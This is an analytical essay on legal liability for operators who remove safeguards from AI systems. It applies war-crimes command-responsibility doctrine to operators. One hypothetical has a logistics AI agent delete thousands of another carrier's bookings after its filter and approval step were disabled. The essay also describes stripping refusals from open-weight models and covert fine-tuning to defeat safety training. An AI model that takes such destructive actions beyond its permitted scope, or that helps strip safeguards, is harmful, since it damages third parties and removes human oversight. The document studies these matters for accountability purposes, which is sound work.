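# Holding operators accountable when they strip safeguards from deployed AI systems

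## What it means to strip safeguards, and who does it

An AI system in everyday use includes a trained model, filters, instructions, access limits and people who check the model's work. Everything on that list except the model is a safeguard, which means it restricts what the system will or can do. The developer, the organisation that trained the model, builds some of the safeguards. Others belong to the operator, the person or organisation that runs the system and can change its set-up. A hospital that runs a chatbot on a rented model is an operator, and so is a developer that runs its own model.

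Removing a safeguard means deliberately deleting, weakening, switching off or overriding it. Some operators do this to get answers the model would otherwise refuse to give, and others only to make the work go faster. If the system then harms someone, several people might be liable, but few rules were written for such cases. One rule that might apply is superior responsibility, which comes from the law of war and makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Whether it can apply to someone who commands software depends on that person's control and knowledge, which vary considerably between kinds of removal.

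### The layers, and who controls them

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company behind ChatGPT published in November 2026, names four kinds of protection: alignment (training the model to behave as intended), sandboxing (confining it to a closed-off computing environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. A business that puts an AI agent to work, meaning a system that acts through software tools as well as answering questions, normally adds instructions and approval steps of its own. For an operator who rents a model over the internet, control over the layers divides roughly like this:

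| Safeguard | What it does | What the renting operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines requests that its developer trained it to decline | Some of them, by instruction, or by further training where the developer offers it |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs screen requests and answers and block some of them | Its own filters; the developer's stay unless the developer relaxes them |
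| Operator instructions | Standing text sets out the model's job and its limits | All of them |
| Tool permissions | Settings fix which accounts, files and programs an agent can reach | All of them, within its own systems |
| Monitoring | People or programs review the system's actions and raise alarms | Its own monitoring, not the developer's |
| Human approval | The agent waits until a person confirms an action | All of it |

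An operator can instruct a model out of some trained refusals but not others. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority, and when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither customers nor users can override, from defaults, which hold only until someone asks for something else. The hard rules mostly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or physical harm, break the law or undermine the order of authority. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 and that most rules are still defaults. An operator who changes a default is using the product in a way its developer meant to allow, and it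 would be odd for a court to treat that as misconduct. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet follow the document in full. A model can therefore break a hard rule even when nobody has removed a safeguard, so a claimant who blames a removal has to show that it caused the model's behavior.

Retraining a model does not by itself disable the safeguards outside it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to enforce rules on AI systems while they run, concludes that policy checks, sandboxes and tool authorisation can survive a change to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) because separate software enforces them. They fail if whoever changed the weights also controls that software, as an operator usually does. So the safeguards that best resist an outside tamperer are often the ones an operator can switch off most easily, with one setting and no knowledge of machine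 learning.

### Four situations

The same technical change can be authorised in one setting and a breach in another. In the mildest case, the developer permits it. Under a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI relaxes its own filters for security professionals it has vetted. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three levels of access. The general public gets GPT‑5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get it with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware or confirming that a patch closes a hole. A smaller group gets a preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which is meant for jobs like authorised penetration testing, where a specialist attacks a client's systems with the client's consent to find weak points. Safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems. Users of the most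 permissive version also accept stronger identity checks and account controls. When a developer grants permission this way, it knows who received the looser version and for what purpose.

An operator who goes beyond the agreed purpose, or who never had permission, may be in breach of contract. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT‑4 through OpenAI's own customer interface until it acted on harmful instructions. Fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples, and in the cases the paper examined it typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A breach gives the developer a claim against the operator. It does little directly for people harmed by the system who have no contract with either party, although the broken term may help prove that the operator had notice of the danger. The paper also points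 to research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data eroded a model's safety training. That is not removal, because it was unintentional, but whoever fine-tuned the model may still have been careless in not testing the result.

Contracts are less effective once the model is on the operator's own machines. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change, the operator controls everything listed in the table, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges safeguards on such models much easier to remove than those on closed ones. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) tried to count the people who remove them. It searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for material published between January 2024 and March 2026, and found 3,471 original models with trained refusals intentionally removed, along with 8,164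 repackaged copies. These figures are approximate, because an AI model did the sorting and the counts are of repositories (project pages). At least 1,055 accounts published the originals, and 61% of them published just one. Copying was far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. Output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after a tool that automates the work appeared in late 2025, which weakens the *International AI Safety Report*'s reassurance, from February 2026, that many users lack the skill to remove safeguards.

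10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. One person strips the model, another repackages it, and a third may build a product on the copy. This division of labour complicates liability because the third person operates the system but removed nothing. A court could fault that operator for choosing a model known to lack its safeguards, but a rule that covers only removal would not apply to that choice.

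In the remaining case, a developer loosens safeguards on its own system. OpenAI, for example, says it trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber primarily to be more permissive on security tasks. Developers also have a safety reason to do this in private. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must examine the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. The direct way to measure that harm is to make a stripped copy and test it. Because no outside party set the limits, there is no contract to break, and outsiders may not learn of the change. An unreleased OpenAI model also reached other companies' systems during internal testing in 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), though whether reduced safeguards played a part is a separate question.

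Removing a safeguard can be the responsible choice. A filter that blocks questions about attack code also blocks defenders who need to test whether a patch worked. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models slow down teams responding to a live attack while the attackers work without such limits. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in this argument, but OpenAI concedes much the same point through its access levels. A law that punished every removal would therefore punish some people whose work benefits the public. Liability has to depend on something more than the removal itself, such as what the operator knew about the danger or what it put in the safeguard's place.

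### The logistics firm

A hypothetical case makes the choice of defendant concrete. A logistics firm rents an AI agent from a developer. The agent books lorries, moves delivery slots and makes entries in other carriers' booking systems. Two safeguards limit what it can do there. A dispatcher must approve every action that touches another company's data, and an action filter, a small program separate from the model, blocks mass deletions. During a busy week, approval requests pile up. The operations manager tells an engineer to switch off both safeguards, which takes the engineer a few minutes. That night, the agent deletes several thousand bookings from another carrier's system while trying to free a slot, and that carrier's lorries stand idle for two days.

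The developer, the firm, the manager and the engineer could each be liable. The developer trained the model and supplied the agent with both safeguards on, along with the settings that turn them off. If the developer's terms allow customers to use those settings, the removal was permitted; if they forbid it, the firm is in breach. The firm, as the operator, gained from the faster bookings, and in many legal systems an employer must compensate for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The manager decided to turn the safeguards off. The engineer did so under instruction, and may have known better than anyone what the filter had been catching.

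*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) suggests a way to divide fault between a developer and a business that customises its model. It treats any output as the joint product of both. If someone keeps an untouched copy of the base model, investigators can run it under standard tests, and if it behaves properly, the fault reasonably lies with the customisation. This works well when the operator has retrained the model, but badly in the logistics firm's case. Nobody altered the model, so the untouched copy might well attempt the same deletion, and the test would then implicate the developer. The firm removed the two things that would have stopped the command, so a comparison has to include them to detect what the firm did.

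### Fault and proof

The manager plainly meant to switch the safeguards off, but courts usually ask about the defendant's attitude to the harm, and nobody at the firm wanted to harm the carrier. *Mens rea* is the legal term for the state of mind that a crime requires. The grades of *mens rea* below broadly follow the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state criminal laws. Other countries draw the lines somewhat differently.

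A manager who used the agent to cripple a competitor on purpose acted with intent. One who did not want this but knew that damage was practically certain acted with knowledge. Neither fits the facts as told. Recklessness, which means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk, might fit if the manager had read a report that the filter had blocked three mass deletions in the past month. A manager who never saw the report and never asked what the filter was for was at most negligent, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person in that position would have noticed. Civil courts award damages for this kind of ordinary carelessness. Criminal courts usually require more than negligence, and when they do punish it, they tend to require a gross departure from reasonable care.

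Strict liability requires less proof than negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm, but not that the defendant was at fault. American courts have long applied it to activities such as blasting with explosives. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in the same category. Under such a rule, the carrier could recover damages without showing what anyone at the firm had read.

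The standard of proof matters as much as the grade of fault. A prosecutor must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant ordinarily has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence leaves a judge 70% sure that the manager had read the report on blocked deletions, the carrier has proved that point for its civil claim, but a prosecutor would not have. Courts put no official number on reasonable doubt, but a 30% chance of error is far too high for a conviction.

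These differences affect whom each side pursues. The carrier wants to recover its losses, so it will probably sue the firm, which has money and perhaps insurance, and it can win by proving that somebody there was careless. A prosecutor charging the manager with a crime of recklessness has to prove what the manager understood before giving the order. That may depend on whether the engineer mentioned the blocked deletions and whether anyone wrote it down.

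## Superior responsibility as courts apply it

Superior responsibility punishes people for failing to act, which criminal law does only where they had a duty to act. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN Security Council set up in 1993, examined the doctrine in a case about a prison camp at Čelebići in Bosnia. In the trial judgment, ICTY (1998), the judges traced the duty to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. Its Article 87 obliges commanders to prevent breaches of the laws of war by people under their control.

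The doctrine covers a short list of crimes, which at the International Criminal Court (ICC) are genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. A prosecutor there could not use it against the logistics firm's manager over deleted bookings. States have copied the doctrine into national law to varying degrees. Case Matrix Network, which publishes guides for war-crimes lawyers, counted at least 16 ICC member states that had adopted all or many of the Court's requirements for military commanders, and at least 50 other states with some provision that punishes commanders. A legislature would have to write a similar rule to cover ordinary harm done by a commercial AI system, and it could choose from several versions of the doctrine.

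All the versions share a structure. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, sets out three elements, and a prosecutor must prove each of them as well as the underlying crime:

1. The superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
2. The superior knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit it or had done so.
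3. The superior did not do what was necessary and reasonable to stop the crime or to punish the people who committed it.

Commanders have separate duties to prevent crimes and to punish them. A commander who first hears of a massacre the next morning could not have prevented it, but is still liable if they fail to punish the culprits.

### Effective control

Zdravko Mucić ran the Čelebići camp in 1992, while guards tortured and mistreated detainees. He had no letter of appointment, and argued that without one the prosecution could not show what authority he had over the staff. The judges looked at what he did, which included arranging transfers, sorting detainees for release or further detention, and controlling the guards. His lawyers had told the court that discipline was far better when he was there and that offenders tried to hide their crimes from him. They meant this in his favour,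 but it helped prove he was in charge. In the appeal judgment, ICTY (2001), the judges upheld the finding and remarked that even his acts of kindness towards detainees were evidence of his power.

The tribunal considered whether the superior had the material ability to prevent and punish the crimes. A formal title is neither necessary nor sufficient, but it creates a presumption of control, which the defendant can rebut by showing that nobody obeyed. The appeal judges also accepted that civilians can be superiors, but only if their control over subordinates is similar to a military commander's, though their powers need not be identical. In another case, which the appeal judges cited, the tribunal had held that submitting reports to the competent authorities could be enough where a commander had no disciplinary powers.

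According to *Prosecutor v. Delalic*, a summary of the trial judgment, the court acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who was charged only as a superior, because the prosecution could not prove a superior-subordinate relationship. The prosecution appealed, arguing that influence over the camp should be enough. IWPR, a news organisation that followed the trial, reports that the appeal judges accepted that subordination can be indirect but held that influence short of effective control was not enough.

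Many people can influence an AI system without controlling it. A consultant who recommends switching off a filter may affect what happens next but have no power to switch the filter back on. The operator usually has that power, though removing safeguards may weaken it. Coco raises the more basic difficulty that the doctrine presupposes a subordinate who can commit a crime, and it is doubtful that software can.

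### Knowledge, from Yamashita to Čelebići

The element of knowledge has changed more than the others. Its modern history begins with General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944 while his troops committed atrocities on a very large scale. A United States military commission tried him in Manila from 8 October to 7 December 1945, according to the trial report in the Legal Tools Database. He was charged with disregarding his duty to control his troops, and the commission sentenced him to death. It held that a commander could be criminally liable where crimes such as murder were widespread and there was "no effective attempt by a commander to discover and control the criminal acts", though it thought it absurd to call a commander a murderer because one soldier had murdered someone.

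Yamashita asked the US Supreme Court to intervene, and lost in February 1946. The Court's opinion, which Justia reproduces, confirmed that a commander must take "such appropriate measures as are within his power" to control the troops. It settled little about what a commander must know to be held responsible, because the question before the Court was whether the military commission had jurisdiction to try him. The military commission's reasoning was hardly clearer. The UN War Crimes Commission, which published reports of these trials, thought that crimes so widespread might show either that Yamashita knew of them or that he had failed in a duty to find out, which are very different grounds for a conviction.

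The military tribunal that tried and acquitted Admiral Soemu Toyoda in Tokyo adopted the broader ground. It asked whether he knew of the atrocities or "should by the exercise of ordinary diligence have learned" of them. Under that test, a commander who never asks questions can be guilty if ordinary diligence would have revealed the crimes.

According to the ICTY appeal judges, the states that negotiated Additional Protocol I considered and rejected an overly broad "should have known" test. Article 86(2), reproduced in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Article 86* (1977), applies to superiors who knew of a breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing one or was going to. The prosecution therefore has to point to information that reached the superior, or was at least available to them. It cannot rely only on what an inspection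 would have found.

The ICTY's statute used a different phrase, "knew or had reason to know". On appeal in the Čelebići case, the prosecution argued that this should also cover superiors who had no information because they had seriously neglected their duty to obtain it. The judges rejected this argument after rereading *Yamashita* and the other post-war cases. They found that where courts had spoken of a duty to know, the defendants had received some warning. In Yamashita's case, the warning was that the crimes were widespread and went on for many months. The judges thought that holding superiors liable simply for failing to stay informed would come close to liability for negligence, or even liability without fault. A commander who sets up no monitoring system may face military discipline, but not necessarily a criminal conviction.

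However, the information need not be detailed. The appeal judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. A report that was available to a commander counts even if the commander never read it, and a court may presume knowledge in someone who had the means to find out and deliberately avoided doing so. Later appeal rulings followed Čelebići on this, and the IRMCT, which took over the tribunal's remaining work, collects them in *Had reason to know standard*.

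The ICRC states the rule more broadly in a short guide to the doctrine. It says that a superior who fails to stay informed can also be liable, though it agrees that this is not strict liability. The difference would matter considerably to anyone running an AI system because, on the ICTY's approach, an operator who never installed monitoring is better placed than one who installed it and ignored the alerts. The presumption about deliberate ignorance limits that advantage because it covers an operator who switches off an existing monitor to avoid seeing its alerts. A prosecutor would still have to prove that purpose, and operators also disable monitoring to save money or stop false alarms.

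### The split inside Article 28

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, restored the "should have known" wording that the Protocol's negotiators had avoided, but only for military commanders and people effectively acting as such. Under Article 28(a), as set out in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, they are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of the crimes. Article 28(b), reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, sets a more lenient test for other superiors, who must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" that subordinates were committing crimes or about to. The crimes must also concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control, so a factory manager would not normally be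 liable for crimes that staff commit at weekends.

Suppose guards at a wartime detention camp beat prisoners every night for six weeks. Their superior, either an army major or the civilian director of a security company, could have stopped the beatings but did nothing. A camp doctor's report listing broken ribs and other unexplained injuries has been unread in the superior's files for a month. The middle row of the table gives the likely result under each test, and the rows around it give the likely results if the superior had less or more information.

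| What reached the superior | Ordinary diligence (Toyoda) | Information available (Protocol I, ICTY) | "Should have known" (Article 28, military) | "Consciously disregarded" (Article 28, civilian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the superior never inspected the camp | Liable | Not liable | Probably liable | Not liable |
| The doctor's report, unread | Liable | Liable | Liable | Probably not liable |
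| A report naming the guards and describing the beatings, read and filed away | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

The major and the director ran the same camp and left the same report unopened, but the ICC would probably convict only the major, because it is hard to consciously disregard information without being aware of it. A prosecutor might succeed against a director who guessed what was in the report and avoided it for that reason. Even then, the defence could argue that a list of injuries does not "clearly" indicate beatings. The gap between the ICTY test and "should have known" is smaller than it may appear from the table. ICTY judges also expected a commander with general warning signs to investigate further, so the gap matters mainly when the superior had no warning at all.

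Most people who run AI systems are civilians, so a legislature that copied Article 28 unchanged would give them the lenient test. Suppose the manager at the logistics firm had received, but not opened, the report that the filter had blocked three mass deletions in a month. Setting aside whether the agent could be a subordinate, the manager would probably be liable under the military test but not the civilian one. If the manager had read the report, the outcome under the civilian test would depend on whether three blocked deletions clearly indicated another attempt. There is a good argument that they did, because only the filter had stopped the earlier attempts.

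In ordinary criminal law, "should have known" is close to negligence and "consciously disregarded" is close to recklessness. The usual justification for holding military commanders to the stricter standard is that armies have strict discipline and train people to use lethal force, so commanders should watch them more closely than an office manager watches a sales team. This looks weaker for a firm whose AI agents can act in thousands of outside systems in a night and whose settings record every command. The lenient standard is also not the only one available for civilians. The ICTY appeal judges left open whether customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, treats civilian and military superiors alike, because Delalić's acquittal made it unnecessary to decide.

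### Reasonable measures, and the Bemba appeal

Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, led an armed movement called the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC). In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to support its president, and some of them murdered, raped and looted civilians. The ICC's trial judges unanimously convicted him as a military commander on 21 March 2016 (American Society of International Law, ASIL). They sentenced him to 18 years. On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two (International Justice Monitor, 2018).

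The reason was partly procedural. The ICC (2018) ruled on appeal that the prosecution had added many of the incidents too late, after another chamber had confirmed the charges. That left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. The majority then held that the trial judges had not properly established that Bemba failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures against these crimes.

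He had taken some measures. An inquiry set up in the first days of the operation led to a court-martial of seven soldiers for looting. He also gave a speech to his troops, wrote to the UN representative in the country and to a human rights organisation, and sent further missions to look into the allegations. The trial judges thought these efforts badly inadequate. The first inquiry, for example, had not pursued reports of rape or examined the responsibility of commanders, and the trials concerned only minor items and small sums of money. The judges said he could have done more, such as training the troops properly, dismissing offenders, issuing clearer orders, or moving units away from civilians.

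The majority on appeal held that such a list was not enough, because comparing the crimes with everything a commander might in theory have done invites hindsight. A court has to identify a specific measure that was available at the time and a reasonably diligent commander would have taken. The accused does not have to prove that the measures taken were sufficient. Commanders may weigh costs and benefits and choose the least disruptive measure, as long as they can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes. The majority added that a response too weak to stop 500 crimes might have been adequate for 20, and that the trial judges had never given even an approximate number of crimes.

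The prosecution must also tell the defendant which measures it says he should have taken. Nobody had told Bemba that these would include moving his troops away from civilians. He said that if he had known, he would have argued that this was impractical or would have exposed soldiers to friendly fire. The majority also thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating from another country.

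A court can hold an investigation's failings against a commander only if it establishes that they were serious, that the commander knew of them, and that correcting them was possible and within the commander's authority. Motive can matter, because a commander has to act in good faith. The trial judges treated Bemba's wish to protect the MLC's reputation as evidence that his measures were not genuine, but the majority on appeal held that a commander can care about reputation and still take effective action.

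Amnesty International's initial analysis tended to agree with critics who thought the majority had applied the requirement too narrowly. The majority seems right to demand a specific measure, since a defendant cannot answer a general accusation of not having done more. Its leniency towards a distant commander is easier to question, because the trial judges had found that Bemba held ultimate disciplinary authority over the troops, and two of his inquiries had operated inside the Central African Republic. The majority mainly faulted the trial judges' reasoning and did not declare his response a model for others. It could have ordered a new trial but acquitted him instead.

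A prosecutor who brought a case on these terms against the logistics firm's manager would have to name what the manager should have done. The obvious answer is that the manager should have left the action filter on, since it blocked only mass deletions and would have caused the firm almost no disruption. The manager has a much better defence for switching off the dispatcher's approvals, which were holding up deliveries in a busy week. Under *Bemba*, the manager could take those delays into account, provided that the filter, or something else left in place, could reasonably be expected to prevent the damage.

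### Whether the failure must have caused the crime

Article 28 makes a superior criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes "as a result of his or her failure to exercise control properly". Lawyers disagree about whether "as a result of" refers to the crimes or to the superior's criminal responsibility. If it refers to the crimes, the prosecution must prove that better control would have prevented them or at least made them less likely. If it refers to the superior's responsibility, the phrase adds nothing to what the prosecution must prove.

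The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute lacked those words, and the tribunal did not require causation. A ruling excerpted by the Case Matrix Network states that there is "no requirement of causality" between a superior's failure to prevent a crime and its occurrence. A comment on the ICC Forum, a website for debate about the Court's law, argues for the same result under Article 28. It calls the second reading plausible and argues that a causation requirement could be confused with the other elements. Timing is also a problem, since failing to punish a crime cannot have caused it. Supporters of causation reply that soldiers who see early crimes go unpunished are more likely to commit later ones. That is true, but it does not show how a failure to punish could cause the first crime or an isolated one.

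Coco writes that the ICC has yet to settle the controversy over whether a superior's failures must be linked to specific crimes, and that two of the three judges in the *Bemba* majority acknowledged this in a separate opinion. The majority judgment observed that the trial judges had not linked Bemba's supposed failures to any of the specific crimes for which they convicted him, but it acquitted him without deciding whether the law requires such a link.

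For the logistics firm, causation would be easy to prove for the filter and difficult for the approval step. The filter had already stopped three mass deletions, so it would very likely have stopped this one. But a dispatcher with hundreds of requests waiting might have approved the deletion without reading it, in which case it would have made no difference that the manager had removed the approval step. If the law requires causation, the prosecution has to rule out that possibility beyond reasonable doubt. If it does not, the manager could be guilty of failing to maintain the approval step even if it would not have prevented the deletion.

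### Sharing in the crime, or neglecting a duty

How much that result matters depends on what the superior is guilty of. One view treats superior responsibility as a way of taking part in the subordinate's crime, so a commander whose soldiers commit murder is guilty of murder. Some early legislation took this view openly, including a French ordinance of 1944 and a Chinese law of 1946, both of which the ICTY trial judges quoted and which classed such superiors as accomplices. Article 28 also makes superiors responsible "for crimes" that others commit. On the other view, the superior commits a separate offence of neglecting a duty, and the subordinate's crime shows how serious the neglect was. The UN Secretary-General's report on the creation of the ICTY supports both views, describing the superior's liability as "imputed responsibility or criminal negligence". The tribunal's appeal judges tried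 commanders for their own failure to act, and declined to call the doctrine vicarious liability, meaning automatic liability for someone else's wrong.

The choice affects the other disputes. Convicting someone of murder seems unfair if they were merely careless and their carelessness changed nothing, so there is a strong case for requiring both causation and a more serious degree of fault for that conviction. If the conviction is for neglect, negligence is the natural standard and causation matters less, but the sentence should be lower. Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law, in force since 2002, uses both approaches. A superior who knowingly lets a subordinate commit a crime faces the same punishment as the subordinate, while one who negligently fails to supervise faces at most three years in prison.

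Coco suggests that if courts treated the doctrine as a separate offence, it could grow into a broader duty to take feasible measures against certain crimes, including those involving AI systems, though this would need significant legal development. A legislature could establish such a duty faster by creating the offence itself. If it defined the neglect as leaving a dangerous system without adequate safeguards, a prosecutor would not have to prove that the software had committed a crime. The manager would be guilty of a lesser offence than the accomplice, and the court would still have to decide what a manager who never opened the report should have known.

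## The case for treating an AI system as a subordinate

Some lawyers think judges could hold operators responsible without waiting for a legislature to create a new offence. They argue that a court should treat an AI system as the subordinate of whoever is in charge of it, and judge that person as it would judge a commander who failed to control soldiers. They developed the idea for weapons and military targeting, but much of it also fits a business that strips safeguards from a commercial AI agent.

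### Why software might count as a subordinate

In an essay for War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, a former commander of American airmen argues that a tool cannot choose to break a rule, but a subordinate, whether a person or an AI agent, can. He notes that a US national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons so that such systems "respect the chain of command".

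Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that programs able to select and attack targets in computer networks without further instruction can be treated as subordinates, whether or not software makes choices. They argue that soldiers are subordinates because they act within an organised system that sets their objectives, supervises them and can correct them, even though they make many decisions alone. A cyber weapon can operate within the same kind of system, though commanders control it by technical means, such as limits in its code, and not through personal authority. A weapon that misreads its data and attacks the wrong network is still carrying out an order, but if it pursues a goal entirely outside the commander's instructions, the commander lacks effective control and is not responsible. The logistics firm's agent probably belongs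 in the first group, since it deleted the bookings while trying to free a delivery slot, which was its job.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, call such systems "digital subordinates". Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza. According to press reports they cite, Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as potential militants, with an error rate of up to 10%. Analysts often spent 20 seconds on each, mainly checking that the target was male. Human approval was required, but it can have caught few of the errors. Scharf and Bazzy argue that charging only the analysts would excuse the people who built the system and the commanders who authorised such a cursory review.

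Superior responsibility requires an underlying crime, which a machine without a guilty mind may be unable to commit, as the legal blog Rethinking SLIC notes. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the wrongful act should be enough. A soldier with a severe mental impairment may kill civilians without being guilty of a crime, but a commander who could have stopped the killing should still be liable. Commanders must also intervene before a crime is complete, when nobody can yet establish every element of it. This reply is weaker for crimes such as intentionally attacking civilians, because the attacker's intent distinguishes the crime from an accident.

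### A commander's duties, translated into safeguards

Scharf and Bazzy start from a commander's three duties: to train subordinates, to intervene before they commit violations, and to discipline them afterwards. For them, training an AI system means designing it to comply with the law of war, testing it in controlled conditions and correcting its errors. Intervening requires monitoring the system in real time and being able to override or halt it. Because software is not sentient and cannot be disciplined, they would discipline the people responsible instead. Investigators would first use the system's records to trace how it reached its decision.

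Buchan and Tsagourias are more specific about prevention. They say a commander should make sure the weapon works as expected, resists tampering, operates only in certain places and for a limited time, and can recognise a list of protected targets. The commander should also supervise it in real time. If a design flaw leads to a crime, the commander must get the flaw repaired or withdraw the weapon. They do not expect anyone to check every line of code.

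Nearly all of these measures are safeguards, so a commander's duties correspond closely to the things an operator can remove:

| Duty | With soldiers | With an AI system | A removal or failure that would breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Teach the law of war, run exercises | Train refusals, test the system, correct errors | Retraining the model so that it no longer refuses |
| Stay informed | Demand reports, inspect units | Monitor the system, keep logs | Switching off monitoring |
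| Prevent | Issue orders, postpone operations, suspend violent soldiers | Use filters, limited permissions, approval steps and an off switch | Disabling a filter or an approval step |
| Punish or repress | Investigate and punish offenders | Investigate, repair or withdraw the system, discipline the people responsible | Leaving the safeguard off after an incident |

Removing a safeguard is a clearer breach than designing a system poorly. The *Bemba* appeal judges required a specific measure that was available at the time, and a safeguard that was running until the defendant switched it off was plainly available. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonably diligent person would have kept it on.

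*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) compares the person who runs a military AI system to the handler of a combat dog. The handler is responsible for the dog's mistakes because deciding whether to take off the muzzle includes allowing for them. To make that decision, the handler needs to know what the dog might do without the muzzle, but not how it thinks.

Superior responsibility punishes failures to act, but removing a safeguard is an act. Buchan and Tsagourias note that when a prosecutor proves both direct and superior responsibility for the same conduct, the direct form takes precedence, and the defendant's rank counts as an aggravating factor in sentencing. An operator who removed a filter in order to cause damage would therefore be charged as a perpetrator. Superior responsibility is more useful against an operator who did not aim to cause damage but left the filter off when they could have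 restored it at any time.

### Negligence, but not strict liability

Scharf and Bazzy would apply the "should have known" test to those in charge, treating it as a negligence standard with a duty to seek out reasonably available information. They concede that the test is difficult to apply when nobody can follow the system's reasoning. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon they cannot control, cannot reliably predict or have not tested. The fault then lies in the decision to deploy it. This makes the removal of a safeguard easier to judge than many AI accidents, because the operator does not have to predict the model's reasoning in detail and may only need to find out what the safeguard has been blocking.

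The law may not support such a broad test. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) considers the argument that a commander who knows a system's documented capabilities "should have known" what it would do. The paper points out that the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges rejected a negligence standard in *Blaškić*, as they had in the Čelebići case. Buchan and Tsagourias rely instead on the ICC's different wording, and on a 2009 pre-trial ruling in *Bemba* that this wording creates an active duty to find out. But many of the developers Scharf and Bazzy want to reach are civilians, and a prosecutor would have to prove that a programmer was effectively acting as a military commander to use that wording.

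Strict liability would avoid these disputes, but Scharf and Bazzy reject it, partly because international criminal law has traditionally required moral fault for serious crimes. They criticise Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake for basing a strict rule on joint criminal enterprise. In its widest form, this doctrine makes people who join a criminal plan liable for further crimes that other members foreseeably commit. Scharf and Bazzy reply that foreseeability is itself a fault requirement. They add that the ICC has never applied the widest form and that the special court for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia refused to apply it.

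They also argue that judges could adapt command responsibility without any negotiation, while strict liability would require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute at a time when states are reluctant to accept new limits on how they fight. Some experts fear that reopening the Geneva Conventions would weaken them. The disadvantage of leaving the change to judges is that defendants could reasonably complain that the courts had extended a criminal rule to them after the event.

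### Reading fault from the system's design

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, keep liability with humans but do not make the AI system a legal subordinate. They compare it to an "innocent agent", the criminal-law term for someone who carries out a crime without guilt because another person is using them. Their proposal concerns evidence. A court would examine three features of the system to learn about the people who built, deployed or used it:

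- **Goal-directedness** is evidence of intent. A court looks at what the developer trained or programmed the system to achieve, for example whether it ranked speed above legal compliance.
- **Predictive processing** is evidence of foresight. A developer whose system logged a warning about a risk cannot credibly call that risk unforeseeable.
- **Safety architecture** is evidence of the care taken. Safeguards that fail easily count against the developer if better ones were feasible.

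They then draw a graph that links each person, company and AI system, and weight each link by how much it contributed to the harm. In their hypothetical, a user asks an agent for a market report, and it launches other agents that copy protected material. If the user's request was innocent and the developer had ignored warnings in the logs, most of the weight falls on the developer. If the user deliberately bypassed access restrictions, the user's link also gets a heavy weight. More generally, a user who circumvents robust safeguards bears primary liability. If the harm was unforeseeable and no flawed safeguard enabled it, nobody is at fault, so the scheme is not strict liability either.

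Mukherjee and Chang take their standard of care from a 1947 American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that keeping the logistics firm's filter on would have cost $500 in a week, and that a mass deletion costs the other carrier $200,000. The filter had blocked three deletions in a month, or about 0.75 a week. The expected loss from a week without it is 0.75 × $200,000 = $150,000, which is 300 times the cost of keeping it on. The approval step might fail this test. If the filter is on and the chance of a harmful action getting past it is 2% a week, dropping approvals adds at most $4,000 to the expected loss, so approvals that cost the firm $20,000 in late deliveries would not be worth keeping.

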